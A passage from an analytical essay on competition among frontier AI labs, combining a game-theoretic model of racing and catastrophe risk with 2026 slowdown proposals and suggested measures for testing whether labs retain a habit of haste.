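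In the model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period, by at least:

threshold = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much a lab loses by waiting a month for its reward. κ is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. In Gan's main scenario there are three labs, r is 0.25%, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. The threshold is therefore 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% for each month of delay.

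If one rule set the same pace for every lab, the threshold would be only r, or 0.25%. Someone wins the prize at any common pace, so the labs as a group gain nothing from hurrying to win it. The rule would also reflect the harm to all the labs, while a lab deciding alone counts only its own share.

| Situation | Threshold for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
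|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, head start half as valuable | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, head start worth nothing | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose κ to make racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, so competition for the prize had to account for whatever the other terms did not. Its share of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule also falls if catastrophe is less likely. Averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes, that share is 65% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if it is 25%.

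Both models predict that if a rival leaves or a head start becomes less valuable, the remaining labs will put less into speed, because firms in the models respond to the incentives they face and have no habits. In Gan's model, making a head start half as valuable cuts spending on capability by more than four-fifths. If real labs changed much less than their incentives did, that would suggest the models leave something out, which could be a disposition. But each lab in Gan's model keeps the same research share throughout, so the model compares races of different intensity and does not follow one race as it eases.

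Both models also cover the case where one lab slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down too if the first lab's commitment to slowing down is convincing. In Gan's main scenario, if one lab adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

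Real events give some support to the incentive view. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. The simulated AI race described earlier also fits that view, since players seemed to respond mainly to their rival's last move.

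Anthropic's six-week delay seems harder for the incentive view to explain. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Under Gan's assumptions, however, finishing six weeks late would lower a lab's chance of winning the prize only from 33% to about 31%. A company that cared even moderately about safety or its reputation might accept that loss, so the delay does not refute the incentive view. It does suggest that any disposition to hurry at Anthropic is too weak to stop its leaders from slowing down when they choose to.

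### Labs that ask for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among leading developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

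Amodei went further in September, when he called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

These appeals are better explained by continuing pressure to race than by a lasting disposition to hurry. People who had come to see haste as normal would have little reason to ask someone to stop them. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that a company may want rules for the whole industry because they would let it spend more on safety without falling behind, so the appeals need not come from public spirit.

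Companies risk little by asking for a slowdown, though, when the government is unlikely to agree. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered that the United States could not pause because China would not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump also rejected the idea. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that rules for frontier labs would let the existing leaders shut out newcomers. The pauses in training are better evidence than the appeals because the companies lost time by pausing.

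The appeals also come from individuals, including senior leaders, and an organisation's habits can differ from their wishes. A chief executive may sincerely want to slow down while the release tools still require only one approval and managers still promote whoever ships first. Goldman Sachs's slow move away from short-term funding is one example of this gap. If frontier labs have acquired lasting habits from the race, these will probably show up as a similar gap between what leaders ask for and what their staff do.

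### The slowdown on offer

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

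The speed limit is the most useful part for testing a disposition. After training a much more capable model, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve the next generation. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

As of early December 2026, this was still a proposal. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on its own models and may extend its pretraining delay beyond January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

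Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. It is voluntary, covers safety controls and audits, and sets no limit on speed. Gan argues that these terms will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

A compulsory wait would limit what labs can do without necessarily making them less eager to win. If every lab waited 90 days, the leader would still be ahead, and a lab that cheated would still gain. Slowing down under such a rule would show only that labs obey the law. To test whether the race left a lasting trait, researchers would have to look at choices the rule leaves open and check separately whether competitive pressure had fallen.

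### What to record before it starts

Researchers will not be able to tell from public release dates alone whether a lab has slowed down. Musk predicted that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A lab could then appear to have slowed down while using each new model internally as soon as training ended. Researchers should therefore record the number of days between the end of a model's training and its first internal use, and whether anyone had reviewed the model by then. They should also sample the work that labs classify as exempt safety research, since an eager team could label almost anything that way.

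Measuring evaluation time beyond the legal minimum can hide differences in voluntary care between labs. Suppose that, without any rule, one lab would test a model for 50 days and another for five. Under a 60-day rule both would wait 60 days, and neither would show any extra time. Better measures would be the hours of work that go into testing and the share of planned tests that staff complete during the wait. Researchers could also watch models just below the capability threshold, where the rule doesn't apply and each lab still decides for itself.

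To measure waived checks, researchers should list the checks in force on a particular date, such as 1 January 2026, and count how many the lab carries out on each later model, whether or not its policy still requires them. If they counted only departures from a lab's current rules, a lab could improve its score by deleting rules. Anthropic, for example, has removed its original promise to pause, so failing to pause would no longer count as a departure. The law may also complicate the count, because Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's AI safety law, SB 53, alongside its own policy, as thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Researchers would need to know which document the staff follow.

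Researchers can measure staffing by the share of technical staff who work on safety and by how long people who transfer to safety work stay in it. If Anthropic's transferred staff drifted back to capability work while the slowdown was still in force, that would suggest the organisation had trouble staying slow. Job titles can mislead, so researchers should also record what these people work on.

Embedded evaluators could collect most of this, although thezvi reports that their access has so far fallen short of what the labs promised. They should start well before any compulsory slowdown. Otherwise it would be impossible to separate the effects of inspection and the slowdown, as it was at the weapons sites. If evaluators have been in a lab for a year and the number of waived checks falls only when the slowdown begins, their presence is unlikely to be the main reason for the fall.

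Logs from 2025 would also make a better baseline than records from autumn 2026. Anthropic had already begun moving staff and delaying work by late 2026, so the later records would understate how hasty it had been. The 2025 logs would also show whether staff who now have more time are catching up on neglected work. Diario TI reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Clearing such a backlog points to a capability trap rather than a disposition to hurry.

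### Older labs, newer labs and shared founders

If founding is a sensitive period, labs founded during the race should find it harder to slow down than labs founded before it. To test this, researchers first have to decide when the race began. If they choose November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all count as founded before the race, and Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, counts as founded during it. If they choose 2015, when OpenAI was founded, Anthropic also counts as founded during the race. They should fix the date before they see the results, or at least report results for both dates.

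The older labs may have had a second sensitive period. Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind in 2023, which brought new managers and procedures in the middle of the race. Some of the merged lab's earlier habits could still return in a slowdown. New labs may also hurry because they are behind or short of money, so a simple comparison by founding date would not separate an imprint from the effects of present pressure.

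Many of these labs have a founder who previously worked at another lab. Keenable's *Eleven labs trace back to Google DeepMind* lists 33 links from nine parent labs to 27 labs founded between 2015 and 2026, where a link means that at least one founder had worked at the parent. One chain runs from Google's AI teams to OpenAI, then to Anthropic, and from Anthropic to Humans&, Ricursive and Mirendil. The list is machine-generated and incomplete, so it is only a starting point for research.

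Labs founded by people from the same parent organisation are less independent as evidence. If each parent had produced three of the 27 labs, and labs with the same parent had a correlation of 0.5, the 27 would provide about as much information as 14 unrelated labs. Researchers could also use these links to test whether founders carry habits with them, since earlier work on start-ups found that how strongly a culture transfers depends on how coherent and unusual it is.

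Some founders, however, left because they disagreed with their employer. Amodei led work on GPT-3 at OpenAI before he helped to found Anthropic, and some people see him as a safety-minded leader who broke away, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). Such a founder may do the opposite of the parent lab on the issues they argued about. Founders are more likely to carry over, without noticing, habits that nobody argued about, such as how many people must approve a training run or when a team considers a test finished. If a new lab shared these habits with its parent but not with labs that had other parents, its founders probably brought them.

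### What would support or refute a disposition

The predictions below assume that a slowdown has really reduced the advantage of being first.

| What researchers record | If behaviour follows present pressure | If the race has left a disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Testing effort | It rises soon after pressure falls, even where no rule requires it | It rises only where a rule requires it |
| Checks from the fixed list | Staff resume them once they have cleared any backlog | Staff keep skipping them despite having time |
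| Safety staffing | Transferred staff stay while pressure is low | Staff drift back to capability work |
| Internal use before review | It becomes rare | It continues wherever the rules allow it |
| Labs that raced longer | They relax about as much as newer labs under equal pressure | They relax less |

A wait of 90 days is too short to show a lasting trait. Labs will have made plans, hired people and ordered computing power for the faster schedule, and some haste would continue for months because nobody had changed those plans. Two years of lower pressure would be a fairer test. If haste fell quickly, though, that would show well before then that any disposition towards it was weak or easy to override.

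Fast hiring is less of a problem over 90 days. If half of a lab's staff are new each year and they take on half of the lab's culture, the earlier calculation gives that culture a half-life of 2.4 years. About 93% of it would remain after 90 days, so new staff could not explain a sudden drop in skipped checks. After two years only about 56% would remain, and new staff could explain a drop. Researchers should therefore compare people who joined before the slowdown with those who joined after it.

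Most of the leading labs are still run by the people who led them through the race, so it is hard to separate a lab's habits from its chief executive's temperament. If a lab kept rushing during a slowdown under the same leader, either could be the cause. A change of leader during the slowdown would help, especially if the successor came from outside. If staff then went on skipping the same checks, that would suggest habit. If no leader leaves, researchers can compare teams within a lab, since a chief executive's temperament should affect all of them, while a habit may be stronger in the teams that raced hardest.

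Competition from foreign labs is the most serious confounder. An American law would not bind Chinese labs, and Amodei estimates that the leading American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of them. According to Alberto, China's leaders dismissed his September proposal as a "Cold War playbook". If American labs stayed hasty under an American-only slowdown, fear of Chinese competitors would explain it as well as a lasting habit of haste would. If they became more careful in ways the law did not require, despite that rivalry, it would be strong evidence that the race had not left them with such a habit.
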